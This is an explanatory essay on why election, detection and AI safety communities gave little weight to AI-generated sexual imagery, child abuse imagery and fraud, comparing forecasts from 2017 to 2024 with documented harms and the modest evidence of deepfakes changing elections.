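# Why generative AI risk agendas gave little weight to the harms that came to dominate

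## What is a risk agenda, and how can one tell that it underweights a harm?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Since 2017, when the first AI face-swap videos spread online, governments, technology companies and researchers have prepared for its misuse. Most had in mind fakes that swing an election or leave people unable to trust any recording. Much of the harm that police, hotlines and researchers have since documented instead involves sexual images of people who never agreed to them, sexual abuse imagery of children, and fraud against private individuals. Some researchers conclude that the priorities were wrong. They may be right, but reaching that conclusion takes several steps, and it is easy to skip one.

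A risk agenda is the set of harms to which a community devotes its attention, money, research and rules. It is based on anticipated harm, which people have forecast. Years later, one can compare it with realised harm, which somebody has documented.

### The basic terms

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, traces the word to a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in late 2017 released face-swap videos, mostly of celebrities in pornographic scenes. The first media to carry the name were therefore mostly sexual. *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, defines the term more broadly, to include fakes with nobody in them, such as an invented battlefield. The narrower definition better suits a question about who gets hurt, because it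 requires a real person. Neither definition covers "cheapfakes", which need no AI. The best-known is a clip of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down to make her seem to slur her words.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude imagery of an adult that someone makes or shares without that adult's consent. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) adds that the person must be real and identifiable, so a nude of an invented woman does not count. Traditional NCII consists of real photographs. AI can also generate it, for example through a nudify app, which turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. From here on, "NCII" refers only to the AI-generated kind.

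Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children. It is illegal in most countries, even when AI produced it. Consent is irrelevant to whether imagery counts as CSAM, and some legal definitions include imagery in which no real child appears.

Voice cloning uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice. Ofcom says some models need only a few seconds of recorded speech. It also cites a safety company's estimate that the price of a clone fell from over $10,000 to a few dollars within a year.

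### Three communities with different targets

Complaints that "the AI field" overlooked sexual deepfakes tend to treat three groups of people as one. A complaint that is true of one group may not be true of the others.

People who work on election and disinformation policy (lawmakers, electoral officials, the policy staff of social media companies) wanted to stop fakes from deceiving voters. Their best-known joint text is the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), a voluntary agreement for technology companies. It covers convincing AI-generated media that "deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice, or actions" of candidates, election officials and other key figures, along with false information about how to vote. Because of the word "deceptively", a nude of a candidate that its maker openly presents as fake would seem to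 fall outside the definition, however much it harms the candidate.

Researchers in deepfake detection build software that tells real media from fake. Part of their money came from defence budgets. DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US military, said its Semantic Forensics programme aimed to "defend against large-scale, automated disinformation attacks". When it announced the research teams in 2021, DARPA said their tools should make it hard for manipulators to pass altered media off as authentic. Raza argues that between 2017 and 2019 the wider field came to define the threat as face-swapped or talking-head video of public figures, and then spread that definition through its benchmarks, the shared datasets and scoring rules that researchers use to compare methods. The usual task was to classify a video, or a single frame, as real or fake. The early benchmarks therefore covered the technique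 used in the 2017 Reddit videos but not what the videos were for.

The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and company teams concerned mainly with severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its boundary is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) observes that many in the field would accept a very broad definition, on which any project that aims to reduce harm from AI is AI safety. That definition plainly includes work on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). In practice, the paper argues, people in the field often speak and act as though AI safety dealt with catastrophic risks from future systems. Counts of papers fit that description. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 72% fell into three areas: interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find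 its failures) and alignment training (shaping a model's behaviour towards what people intend). About 1% studied people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of AI safety and AI ethics papers and found words for catastrophic risk only in the safety papers. AI ethics is a separate community, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes as giving priority to fairness, accountability and the immediate social effects of algorithms.

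The separation is only partial. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, but its chapter on risks still opens with scams, voice clones and NCII. Three of the four researchers who wrote the legal study by Mai and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also evaluates the most advanced models. AI companies publish their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

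### Viewer harm and subject harm

Election policy and detection research both assume that a fake does its damage by fooling somebody, which is true of a large class of fakes. In 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after being fooled by a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, call this viewer-centric harm, or viewer harm for short. It can also spread beyond the person deceived. If everybody knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

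Subject harm is harm to the person shown, and it can occur even when no viewer is deceived. An Instagram account that described itself as sharing only AI-generated images of Indian women posted a nude with the recognisable face of an Indian public figure. The hashtags indicated that the image was made with AI. A user reported it, and Meta's system automatically closed the report after 48 hours without a review. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found in *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) that Meta should have removed the post. The Board rejected labelling the image instead, because the harm came from people sharing and viewing it and "not solely from misleading people about their authenticity".

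The word "solely" is needed because deception can add to the harm. If an employer takes a fake nude for a real one, the woman depicted suffers a second injury, which a label could prevent. But a label does nothing about the humiliation of having colleagues look at the picture, or about her loss of control over her own likeness. Qiwei and colleagues note that forums trading in such material already routinely mark it as fake, and that this has not made it harmless.

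A label at least addresses the right problem when the harm is to viewers, though people overrate how well it works. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels raised participants' accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most participants still missed them.

California lawmakers wrote the distinction into two statutes in 2019. The election law prohibits deceptive media about a candidate unless it is labelled as manipulated, according to the California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's analysis of *AB 730* (2019). Under the law on sexual deepfakes, the California Legislature's *CA AB602*, a disclaimer is not a defence.

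Qiwei and colleagues put the point in a two-by-two table of sexual imagery:

| | Consensual | Not consensual |
|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic** | Artistic nudity that people make of themselves with AI | AI-generated NCII |
| **Authentic** | Consensual pornography | Traditional NCII |

A moderator can use detection software, a watermark (a hidden signal that the generator embeds in its output) or a provenance record (a signed history of where a file came from and who edited it) to tell which row an image belongs in. Because harm depends on the column, even a perfect detector would treat an artist's AI self-portrait and a fake nude of a schoolteacher alike, and it would pass a leaked private photograph as genuine. An official finding that the photograph is authentic could even hurt the victim, by taking away the chance to say that it is fake.

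The table covers only adults, because nothing involving a child can go in the consensual column. It also doesn't apply to fraud, where the row matters a great deal, because a cloned voice works on a parent who takes it for the real child. And the two axes are less independent in practice than on paper. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a 2026 Oversight Board decision, a user had reported an eight-second clip that sexualised a friend, a private individual who had already closed her account. Meta left it up, partly because the woman herself had not complained and the company had no other sign that she was real. The Board answered that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default. On that view, evidence that a sexualised clip of a real person is synthetic is also evidence that the person did not consent, so a detector can help the subject after all, if it triggers removal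 rather than a label. But moderators will then sometimes take down images that their subjects made willingly.

Ofcom sorts deepfakes by purpose into those that demean, defraud and disinform. Demeaning fakes mostly harm their subjects, and the other two kinds mostly harm their viewers. Some cases involve both harms, as when a blackmailer threatens to publish a fake nude of the victim unless they pay.

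### What "underweight" means

A community underweights a harm when the harm's share of the community's effort, *e*, is much smaller than its share of all the damage under consideration, *h*. The ratio *w* = *e* / *h* is 1 when effort is in proportion to damage, and well below 1 when the harm is underweighted. The ratio is easy to calculate, but it is hard to decide what to count as effort and as damage.

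Effort can mean papers, money, statutes or the safeguards that companies build, and any of these can increase without the others. Qiwei and colleagues found no defence designed for NCII among 39 prominent technical papers, which is evidence about research but not about legislation. Raza also measures effort by publications, and compares it with incidents, victims and financial losses.

Harm is less well documented, and researchers commonly measure it in two ways. A content audit counts the fakes that researchers find online and records whom they show, while a victim survey asks a sample of people what has happened to them. Bengio and colleagues cite one of each. The audit estimated that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. In the survey, of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had used AI to make non-consensual intimate images of them. These figures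 are compatible because the first is a share of videos and the second a share of people. The audit's figure also cannot show that sexual fakes do more damage than fraud, because a telephone scam leaves no video online to count. Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited.

Severity is even harder to measure, because counting incidents doesn't show how long each one affects the victim. Ofcom suggests that a fraudulent deepfake may have a short "harm half-life", since it either fools its target or fails, whereas a sexual deepfake can distress the person it depicts for life, even if only the victim sees it.

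Which of two harms ranks as larger can depend on whether one counts victims or money. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people discover fake nudes of themselves in one year and each spend £50 to have them removed, while 100 people each lose £8,000 to callers with cloned voices.

| | Fake nudes | Voice-clone scams | Fake nudes as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
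| Money lost | £50,000 | £800,000 | 6% |

Fake nudes are the larger problem by ten to one if we count victims, but scams are larger by sixteen to one if we count money. Suppose the town spends 20% of its prevention budget on fake nudes. The same budget then gives them too little weight when harm is counted in victims (*w* is about 0.2) and too much when it is counted in money (*w* is about 3.4). We could try to settle the matter by putting a price on distress. If the total harm of a fake nude is valued at more than £800 per victim, fake nudes rank first again, provided the scam victims' own distress counts for nothing. Most people would probably put the figure far above £800, but that is a moral judgement that can't be read from data.

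The ratio also fails for a harm that has not happened. Its *h* is zero, so any effort looks infinitely excessive. That cannot be right for work to prevent a catastrophe, for example. For such harms, one has to use forecasts of probability and severity instead.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"They missed it" can mean that nobody foresaw the harm. This claim can be checked against dated documents, and one clear early warning refutes it, although a warning in a law journal does not prove that engineers read it. The claim is hard to defend for sexual deepfakes, because the word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit user who posted face-swapped pornography in 2017.

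It can also mean that people foresaw the harm but gave it little weight. Showing this requires comparing effort with damage, for a named community and in a stated unit.

Underweighting can also mean that giving the harm little weight was a mistake, but a low *w* is not enough to show this. A householder who insures against fire and is then burgled has not necessarily chosen badly. To judge the choice of risk agenda, one would have to know what the community could reasonably have believed at the time, how bad the other risks were, whether more effort would have prevented much of the harm, and whether somebody else was better placed to deal with it. Similarly, a small number of election fakes could mean that the fear was exaggerated or that the precautions worked. Raza and Qiwei and colleagues both argue from a measured mismatch that the field should change course, and each offers further argument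 because the mismatch alone would not justify that conclusion.

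## What did policymakers and AI developers expect, and who warned of sexual deepfakes?

Sexual deepfakes were public before the best-known forecasts about generative AI came out, which largely rebuts the claim that nobody saw them coming. Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, dates the opening of Reddit's forum for face-swapped pornography to 2 November 2017. Its members put the faces of actresses such as Gal Gadot and Maisie Williams onto existing videos. The forum soon had several thousand visitors, many of whom made videos of their own.

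### What the forecasters feared

Five documents cover the period reasonably well. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might turn AI against people. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) why it had held back its text generator GPT-2. The third document is the transcript of *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), an open hearing of the House Intelligence Committee in the US Congress. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, published its Global Risks Report. A month later technology companies signed the Munich accord on AI and elections.

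| Document | Harms, in the order given | Space for sexual imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | Digital attacks (hacking, tailored scams); physical attacks (drones, hijacked robots); political attacks (surveillance, propaganda, fake video) | One paragraph |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news; impersonation in email; automated abuse on social media | Not among the stated reasons |
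| House hearing, June 2019 (chairman's opening scenarios) | Fake video of a candidate taking a bribe; fake audio of two world leaders; machine-written news | None in the opening; later, about ten of 79 transcript pages, often a single line |
| World Economic Forum, January 2024 (two-year ranking) | Misinformation and disinformation; extreme weather; polarisation; cyber insecurity; war between states | A passing mention |
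| Munich accord, February 2024 | Deceptive fakes of candidates and officials; false information about voting | None |

The 2018 report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, nine months before the Reddit forum opened. The workshop brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, so the report was always likely to focus on drones and hacking. But its scope was wide enough to include fake pornography of a real person. Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and they considered technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or could plausibly arrive within five years.

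*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) anticipated fraud well. One of its main examples is spear phishing, a scam message written for one particular target, often in the name of a friend or colleague. Spear phishing used to take a lot of work, because somebody had to research the victim and write something believable. If AI took over the research and the writing, the report argued, criminals could send tailored scams in bulk, including to people who had never been worth the effort. It predicted that speech synthesis would help with impersonation, and suggested that a chatbot might eventually pose as another person in a video chat, which is close to what happened to the finance worker at Arup six years later. It used voice cloning as an example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full. It also recognized that individuals and small firms would be badly placed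 to defend themselves, and would need protection built into the products they already used.

The paper gives sexual deepfakes one paragraph, about halfway through, in a passage on how media platforms can protect political debate. It says that the phenomenon arose during writing. It notes that the Reddit forums clearly labelled the face-swapped "adult videos" as fictitious, but describes the realism of some as "an early sign of the potential decline of 'seeing is believing'". It does not mention the women in the videos. The argument treats the label as a concession, as if a video that fooled nobody would be a small matter, and so assumes that the harm is mainly to viewers who are deceived. The paragraph ends fairly optimistically, saying that Reddit and other sites, including pornography sites, had begun to crack down and that this had likely slowed the spread at least somewhat.

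OpenAI's forecast was narrower, but the company acted on it. In February 2019 it released only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. A version with 355 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) followed in May. OpenAI released the largest, with 1.5 billion, after it and outside partners had spent nine months studying possible harms. By then the company had found "minimal evidence of misuse". The plan did not cover fake nudes, which was reasonable for a model that produced only text. Two of the three stated fears also concern private people at least as much as voters, since fraudsters impersonate people in emails and automated abuse has victims.

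The precaution worked less well when a company tried it with an image generator. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI began in 2022 by offering Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service. Twelve days later, the model's weights leaked. Weights are the model's learned parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's permission. Serious research on social harms takes at least several weeks and sometimes years, so twelve days left too little time for it.

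The House hearing came four months after the first GPT-2 release. Adam Schiff, the Democratic chairman, began with the 2016 election, when he had worried that Russia would slip forged documents in among the stolen ones. He then played clips, including one in which a cloned voice fooled a journalist's mother. Another used the Reddit forum's technique to put Senator Elizabeth Warren's face on the comedian Kate McKinnon in a comedy sketch. Schiff's "nightmarish scenarios" involved the bribe, the world leaders and the machine-written news. He explained the liar's dividend, and added that viewers who later learn that a video is fake may never quite lose the bad impression it left. None of his examples was sexual, although that lingering impression is also a problem for women in fake sex videos.

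Three of the four witnesses stayed close to that agenda. David Doermann had started DARPA's media forensics programme, the predecessor of the one described earlier. He said he had lost sleep over the thought that adversaries might fabricate a whole event, with pictures from several angles and supporting text, and set off unrest or retaliation before anyone could counter it. Clint Watts, a specialist in influence operations, expected Russia and China to use deepfakes against American officials and institutions, and feared that false videos would bring crowds into the streets. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who had co-written the 2018 report, asked for shared detection tools, more research funding and better measurement of the technology's progress.

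By early 2024 image generators had been publicly available for well over a year, but the official ranking of risks had hardly changed. The World Economic Forum asked about 1,500 experts to rate a fixed list of global risks, and they ranked misinformation and disinformation first over a two-year horizon. Sexual abuse was not on the list, so they could not rank it. The Forum counts something as a global risk only if it would damage a significant share of the world's population, economic output or natural resources. A harm that ruins a few years of life for comparatively few people will tend not to meet that definition, however severe it is for them. The Forum's report does mention non-consensual deepfake pornography, as a new class of crime, alongside stock market manipulation.

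The Munich accord's omission of sexual imagery is limited evidence of how its signatories ranked non-election harms in their own policies. The accord is about elections, as its title indicates, and it shows only what some large companies were willing to promise together in a year of many elections.

### Who raised the alarm

The first warning came from a reporter, Samantha Cole. On 11 December 2017, her article *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 2017) described a video in which Gal Gadot appeared to have sex with her stepbrother. The video showed an approximation of Gadot's face on another woman's body. Cole warned that almost anyone would soon be able to make a convincing video of a real person in an invented scene, sexual or otherwise.

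In a later essay for Vice, Cole explained that the Reddit user "deepfakes" had used freely available algorithms and hundreds of images of one woman's face to train a system to fit that face onto footage of somebody else. This took a good computer and a high tolerance for failure. By mid-January 2018, forum members had packaged the method in an easy program called FakeApp. Cole asked the man behind the account whether he worried that his hobby might hurt people. He said he did not, because any technology could do harm. One of the women affected, a minor YouTube celebrity, was close to tears when she told Cole that she had found out from her middle-school-age viewers, who had come across the videos and wanted to know if it was really her.

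Celebrities were the obvious first targets, since there are hundreds of pictures of them online. Vice reported at the time that Reddit users soon shared fakes of high school girlfriends and other private citizens too. Reddit banned "involuntary pornography" across the site on 7 February 2018 and closed the forum. In a little over three months, the technique, the easy-to-use software, the private victims and a platform ban were all on the public record.

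Legal scholars followed quickly. Chesney and Citron (2018) put a long draft of *Deep Fakes* online in July 2018, and the *California Law Review* published it the next year. Its subtitle, "A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security", puts privacy first, and the article follows the same order. It begins with harm to individuals and organisations, including exploitation through fake sex videos, then covers elections, diplomacy, public safety and trust in institutions. The article also introduced the phrase "liar's dividend".

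In another article, "Sexual Privacy" (*Yale Law Journal*, 2019), Danielle Citron developed the first part of that argument into an early and fairly complete statement of subject harm. She argued that people's control over who sees their bodies and intimate lives deserves its own legal protection. In her view, a deepfake sex video violates that control even though the body on screen is someone else's, because it takes over the victim's sexual identity.

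Citron was also the fourth witness at the House hearing, and used her opening statement to talk about harms "in the here and the now". Her main example was Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist who writes about government corruption and the persecution of religious minorities. In April 2018, after Ayyub published a provocative piece, a deepfake sex video of her spread through social media and WhatsApp, reaching millions of phones by her own account. The next day it circulated with rape threats, her home address and the suggestion that she was available for sex. Ayyub was used to death threats, but after the video she could not work, and she withdrew from online platforms for several months.

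Ayyub's case fits badly into a scheme that separates sexual abuse from threats to democracy, because someone successfully used pornography to drive a political reporter off the internet. A committee worried about democratic institutions could have treated that as part of its subject. It came close when André Carson asked whether deepfakes would deepen distrust of journalists, but Citron mentioned Ayyub in half a sentence and then moved on to the danger that newsrooms would withhold real evidence for fear that it was fake.

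Two members of Congress followed up. Mike Quigley pointed out that the victims under discussion had been democracy, elected officials, corporations and one journalist, and asked about small businesses and individuals who suffer revenge porn. But he ended by asking what could help such people with detection, and Doermann kept to detection in his answer. Doermann imagined a button on every social media post that would check where a video came from. He also described a surreal tornado photograph that he had traced with a reverse image search and found to be genuine.

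When asked about revenge porn, a senior figure in detection research talked about how to tell whether a picture of a tornado is real. Citron had to bring the discussion back to the subject. If a deepfake sex video is prominent in the Google results for an ordinary person's name, and the platform refuses to remove it, detection does nothing for that person. The video is now part of their CV, she said, and "we are going to see a lot of suffering". The exchange shows that harm to the people who view a deepfake is different from harm to the person it depicts.

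Denny Heck asked whether the attack on Ayyub would have been a crime in the United States. Citron replied that it might be cyberstalking, but that offence requires a course of conduct by one person. In a mob, one person posts the screenshot, another the address and a third the words "I am available", so whoever made the video would probably escape prosecution. Citron was drafting a model statute with the law professor Mary Anne Franks to close the gap, and the first state laws came later that year.

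### What people took from the warnings

The committee paid attention to Citron, but mostly on subjects other than sexual deepfakes. Schiff introduced her as the co-author of articles on the effects of deepfakes on "national security and democracy", leaving out privacy, which the subtitle of one article listed first. Terri Sewell asked how to tackle the liar's dividend, and Citron was delighted to hear her own phrase. Her view that platforms should have taken down the slowed-down clip of Nancy Pelosi drew more argument than anything she said about Ayyub, because several members worried about satire and free speech. At the end Schiff returned to the Pelosi clip, Russia and fake recordings of bribes.

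That afternoon, the Associated Press reported on the hearing in *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019), which opens with national security and moves on to the 2020 election. This is a reasonable summary of the hearing, but a reader who saw only the headline and the opening would not have learned that the technology already had victims.

Cole thought the press had done this from the beginning. She wrote in Vice that in major news outlets the story "blitzed straight past sex and consent" and became one about fake news. Reporters wanted to know what would happen if somebody faked a video of Donald Trump launching nuclear weapons. Cole had broken the story and had her own view of how others should have covered it, so her judgement needs some independent support.

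Gosse and Burkell, two researchers at Western University in Canada, provide a certain amount. In a study published in 2020 they examined news articles about deepfakes and found four ways of describing the problem:

- deepfakes are too easy to make and distribute;
- they create false beliefs;
- they undermine the political process;
- they are non-consensual sexual content.

Sexual deepfakes were one of four recurring themes in press coverage, contrary to a strong version of Cole's complaint, that the press had forgotten them. But only this theme is specifically about the person shown, while false beliefs and damaged politics are both about viewers. Gosse and Burkell used discourse analysis, a close reading of how the articles present their subject. This gives good evidence of which themes appeared, but a count would give better evidence of how much space each received.

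They write that the technology "has been used" for fake pornography, but that there is concern it "will soon be used" for political ends. Much of the coverage and policy debate focused on the political uses, even though these were still a forecast and the fake pornography already existed.

By the autumn of 2019, Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, had published a report called "The State of Deepfakes". Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. The total was almost twice what it had counted in December 2018. In a sample of five dedicated deepfake pornography sites and 14 YouTube channels, every subject on the pornography sites was a woman, and nearly all of these women worked in entertainment. Most of the subjects on YouTube were men.

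The 96% became the most quoted figure in the field, but it covers only the videos that one company could find on the open web. It leaves out fakes shared privately, such as one that a boy sends to six classmates. Sites devoted to deepfake pornography are easy to find and count, whereas a political fake may sit unlabelled among millions of ordinary clips, so the true share could have been somewhat lower. Still, the search would have had to miss more than 13,000 non-pornographic deepfakes for the two kinds to be equal in number. The near-doubling casts doubt on the hope, expressed in the 2018 report, that the platforms' crackdown had slowed the spread of deepfakes.

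Deeptrace also described DeepNude, a nudify app that went on sale in June 2019. Its maker withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating. Deeptrace had therefore documented such apps years before they became common.

### Unforeseen, or foreseen and ranked low?

Sexual deepfakes of adults were foreseen. The 2018 report discussed the videos, and the House Intelligence Committee heard in detail how one had affected a named woman. The World Economic Forum mentioned the crime in the same report that ranked misinformation first. These warnings appeared in the forecasters' own documents, so they were not confined to law journals that policymakers might never have read.

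"Ranked low" is a better description, but it does not fit all five documents equally well. It fits the 2018 report best, because that report surveyed malicious uses in general, used a definition that covered sexual deepfakes, and mentioned them as a sign of something else. It also fits the House hearing, though an intelligence committee oversees spy agencies and focuses on foreign adversaries, while other committees handle harassment and criminal law. OpenAI's reasoning was about a text model, so it is little evidence either way, and the Munich accord shows mainly that its signatories were concerned with elections. The Forum's list of risks had no category under which respondents could have ranked sexual abuse.

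The other harms that later became common have different histories. Forecasters foresaw fraud and ranked it high, at least in 2018, when the most prominent forecast of the period put tailored scams and voice impersonation at the start of its first category. It would therefore be unfair to say that forecasters in general cared about politics and ignored crime.

At the hearing, sexual abuse imagery of children came up only as a comparison. Doermann said that platforms had taken child pornography seriously and could make the same effort with manipulated media, which he ranked between satire and child pornography in seriousness. Neither he nor anyone else in the room suggested that the software used to manipulate media might soon produce sexual abuse imagery of children. The explanation that "they did not see it coming" may be closer to the truth for this harm, at least for this committee and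 its witnesses.

Even when the victims were adults, people foresaw the kind of harm better than they foresaw how many victims there would be. The method that Cole described needed hundreds of pictures, a powerful computer and a patient hobbyist, so a reader in 2018 could reasonably have thought that few people would be harmed. That was no longer a reasonable assumption after DeepNude appeared in the summer of 2019.

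## Did AI-generated fakes change elections?

Nobody has shown that an AI-generated fake decided an election, in 2024 or since. Fakes may still have moved some votes without changing the winner, or done damage that vote counts don't measure. But the evidence falls well short of the threat that the House Intelligence Committee heard about in 2019, or the one that the World Economic Forum's experts ranked first in January 2024.

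### Slovakia and New Hampshire

People who think a fake has already swung an election usually point to Slovakia. In September 2023, two days before the parliamentary election, a recording spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that it was made with AI. A rebuttal was hard to get out because Slovak law restricts campaigning and election coverage in the last 48 hours, and Meta's rule on manipulated media covered video but not audio. Progressive Slovakia then lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by about 18% of the vote to 23%.

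Five points is a lot for one recording to account for. In two days, it would have had to switch about 2.5% of all voters, or some 74,000 people, from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or keep twice as many Progressive Slovakia supporters at home. Two exit polls put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, which made the result look like a sudden reversal, but exit polls question people who have already voted, so their error isn't evidence of what the recording did. *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (de Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) found no good evidence that the recording had decided the election, and pointed instead to Slovaks' low trust in institutions and long exposure to pro-Russian disinformation. Nobody seems to have questioned the same voters before and after they heard the recording, as measuring its effect would have required, so it may have changed no votes or a good many.

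The New Hampshire robocall of January 2024 is a weaker case. Shortly before the state's presidential primary, thousands of people received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Biden was not on the ballot because of a dispute over the primary calendar, but he won as a write-in candidate with about 64% of the vote. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, later said he had meant to warn the public about AI.

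The clearest effect was on regulators. Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, calls the robocall a flashpoint. The Federal Communications Commission soon banned AI-generated voices in robocalls and later fined Kramer $6 million.

### What turned up in 2024

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, so the year was a fair test of the forecasts. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that *Wired* had collected from that year's elections. For each case, they asked whether someone had meant to deceive and, if so, how much the same fake would have cost to make without AI.

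Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases in the database. The largest group of these came from campaigns, which apparently just wanted better material in 19 of the 22 cases where they used AI. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to talk to voters. Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters so that the government could not punish the real ones. The other 39 cases were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have made something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. One of the videos turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

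Four of the 78 items in the database of election deepfakes were financial scams that used a politician's face. Kapoor and Narayanan set these aside as a separate problem, and remarked that a more sophisticated video might well make a scam more convincing.

In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute did a similar count of AI-generated fakes that had gone viral. They found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, and saw no sign that any of the 27 had changed a result. They did find that some voters could no longer tell whether genuine material was real, and that some fakes led to abuse of the people depicted, including women shown in sexual images.

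In the United States, the News Literacy Project, an education charity, catalogued about 1,000 pieces of misinformation about the 2024 election and found generative AI in about 6% of them. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a different comparison from the same project, in which cheapfakes were seven times as common as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. One American cheapfake slowed down Kamala Harris's speech to make her sound drunk, a trick also used on Nancy Pelosi five years earlier.

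Like Deeptrace's count, these counts miss fakes shared privately, as well as any good enough to pass as real. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the small total may partly reflect gaps in the database, though they point out that the German Marshall Fund's list, which starts a few months earlier, has only 133 entries. A share of items also doesn't reflect audience size, so a fake that ten million people watch counts the same as one that ten people watch. None of the counts measures how fakes affected votes. There is fairly good evidence that AI fakes were few and replaceable, but the claim that they were harmless is mostly an inference from that.

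In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election, citing online manipulation. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely registered in polls, had come first. The court mentioned undisclosed use of AI, but the intelligence files that the government released mainly described a network of thousands of coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers that brought Georgescu's real videos to a huge audience.

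### Why cheap fakes changed so little

Forecasters in 2018 and 2019 reasoned that if fakes became cheap and convincing, there would be more of them and they would do more damage. The increase in fakes is plausible, but the forecasters skipped several steps in predicting more damage. To change votes, a fake has to reach people who believe it, and some of those people must be open to voting differently and then do so.

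Suppose a state has a million voters and a fake reaches 200,000 of them. If 30% believe it, that is 60,000 people. If a tenth of those, or 6,000, are open to changing their minds, and a tenth of that group switches sides, the fake changes 600 votes. These numbers are invented, but the result would still be 600 if AI made the fake free to produce. A second fake would change more votes only if it reached new people or convinced some whom the first did not.

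Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call distribution the bottleneck. They also argue that people look for material that fits what they already think and are less sceptical when they find it, so a crude fake is good enough for a sympathetic audience and even a perfect one does little to sway a hostile one. Most people who see political fakes, they say, are partisans who had already made up their minds. Simon and Altay reach much the same conclusion in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, based on research on campaigns. They argue that mass persuasion is difficult, the right audience is hard to reach, and using AI to tailor messages to individual voters helps less than its sellers suggest.

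Older evidence suggests that an anonymous clip probably wouldn't change voters' minds easily, since even professional campaigns with large budgets struggle to do so. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments for *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the effect of canvassing, mail and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero.

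Kapoor and Narayanan state one of the argument's limits, which is that it applies best to polarised countries with close races, where the main parties are about equally good at reaching voters and everybody has already heard plenty from both. It applies less well to Slovakia in the last 48 hours of the campaign, when the usual channels for a rebuttal were partly closed.

AI may also help with distribution. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 stories under their names. The operatives placed these stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The outlets already had readers, so easily produced stories gave the operatives access to an audience. That doesn't establish how many people read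 the stories or were influenced by them.

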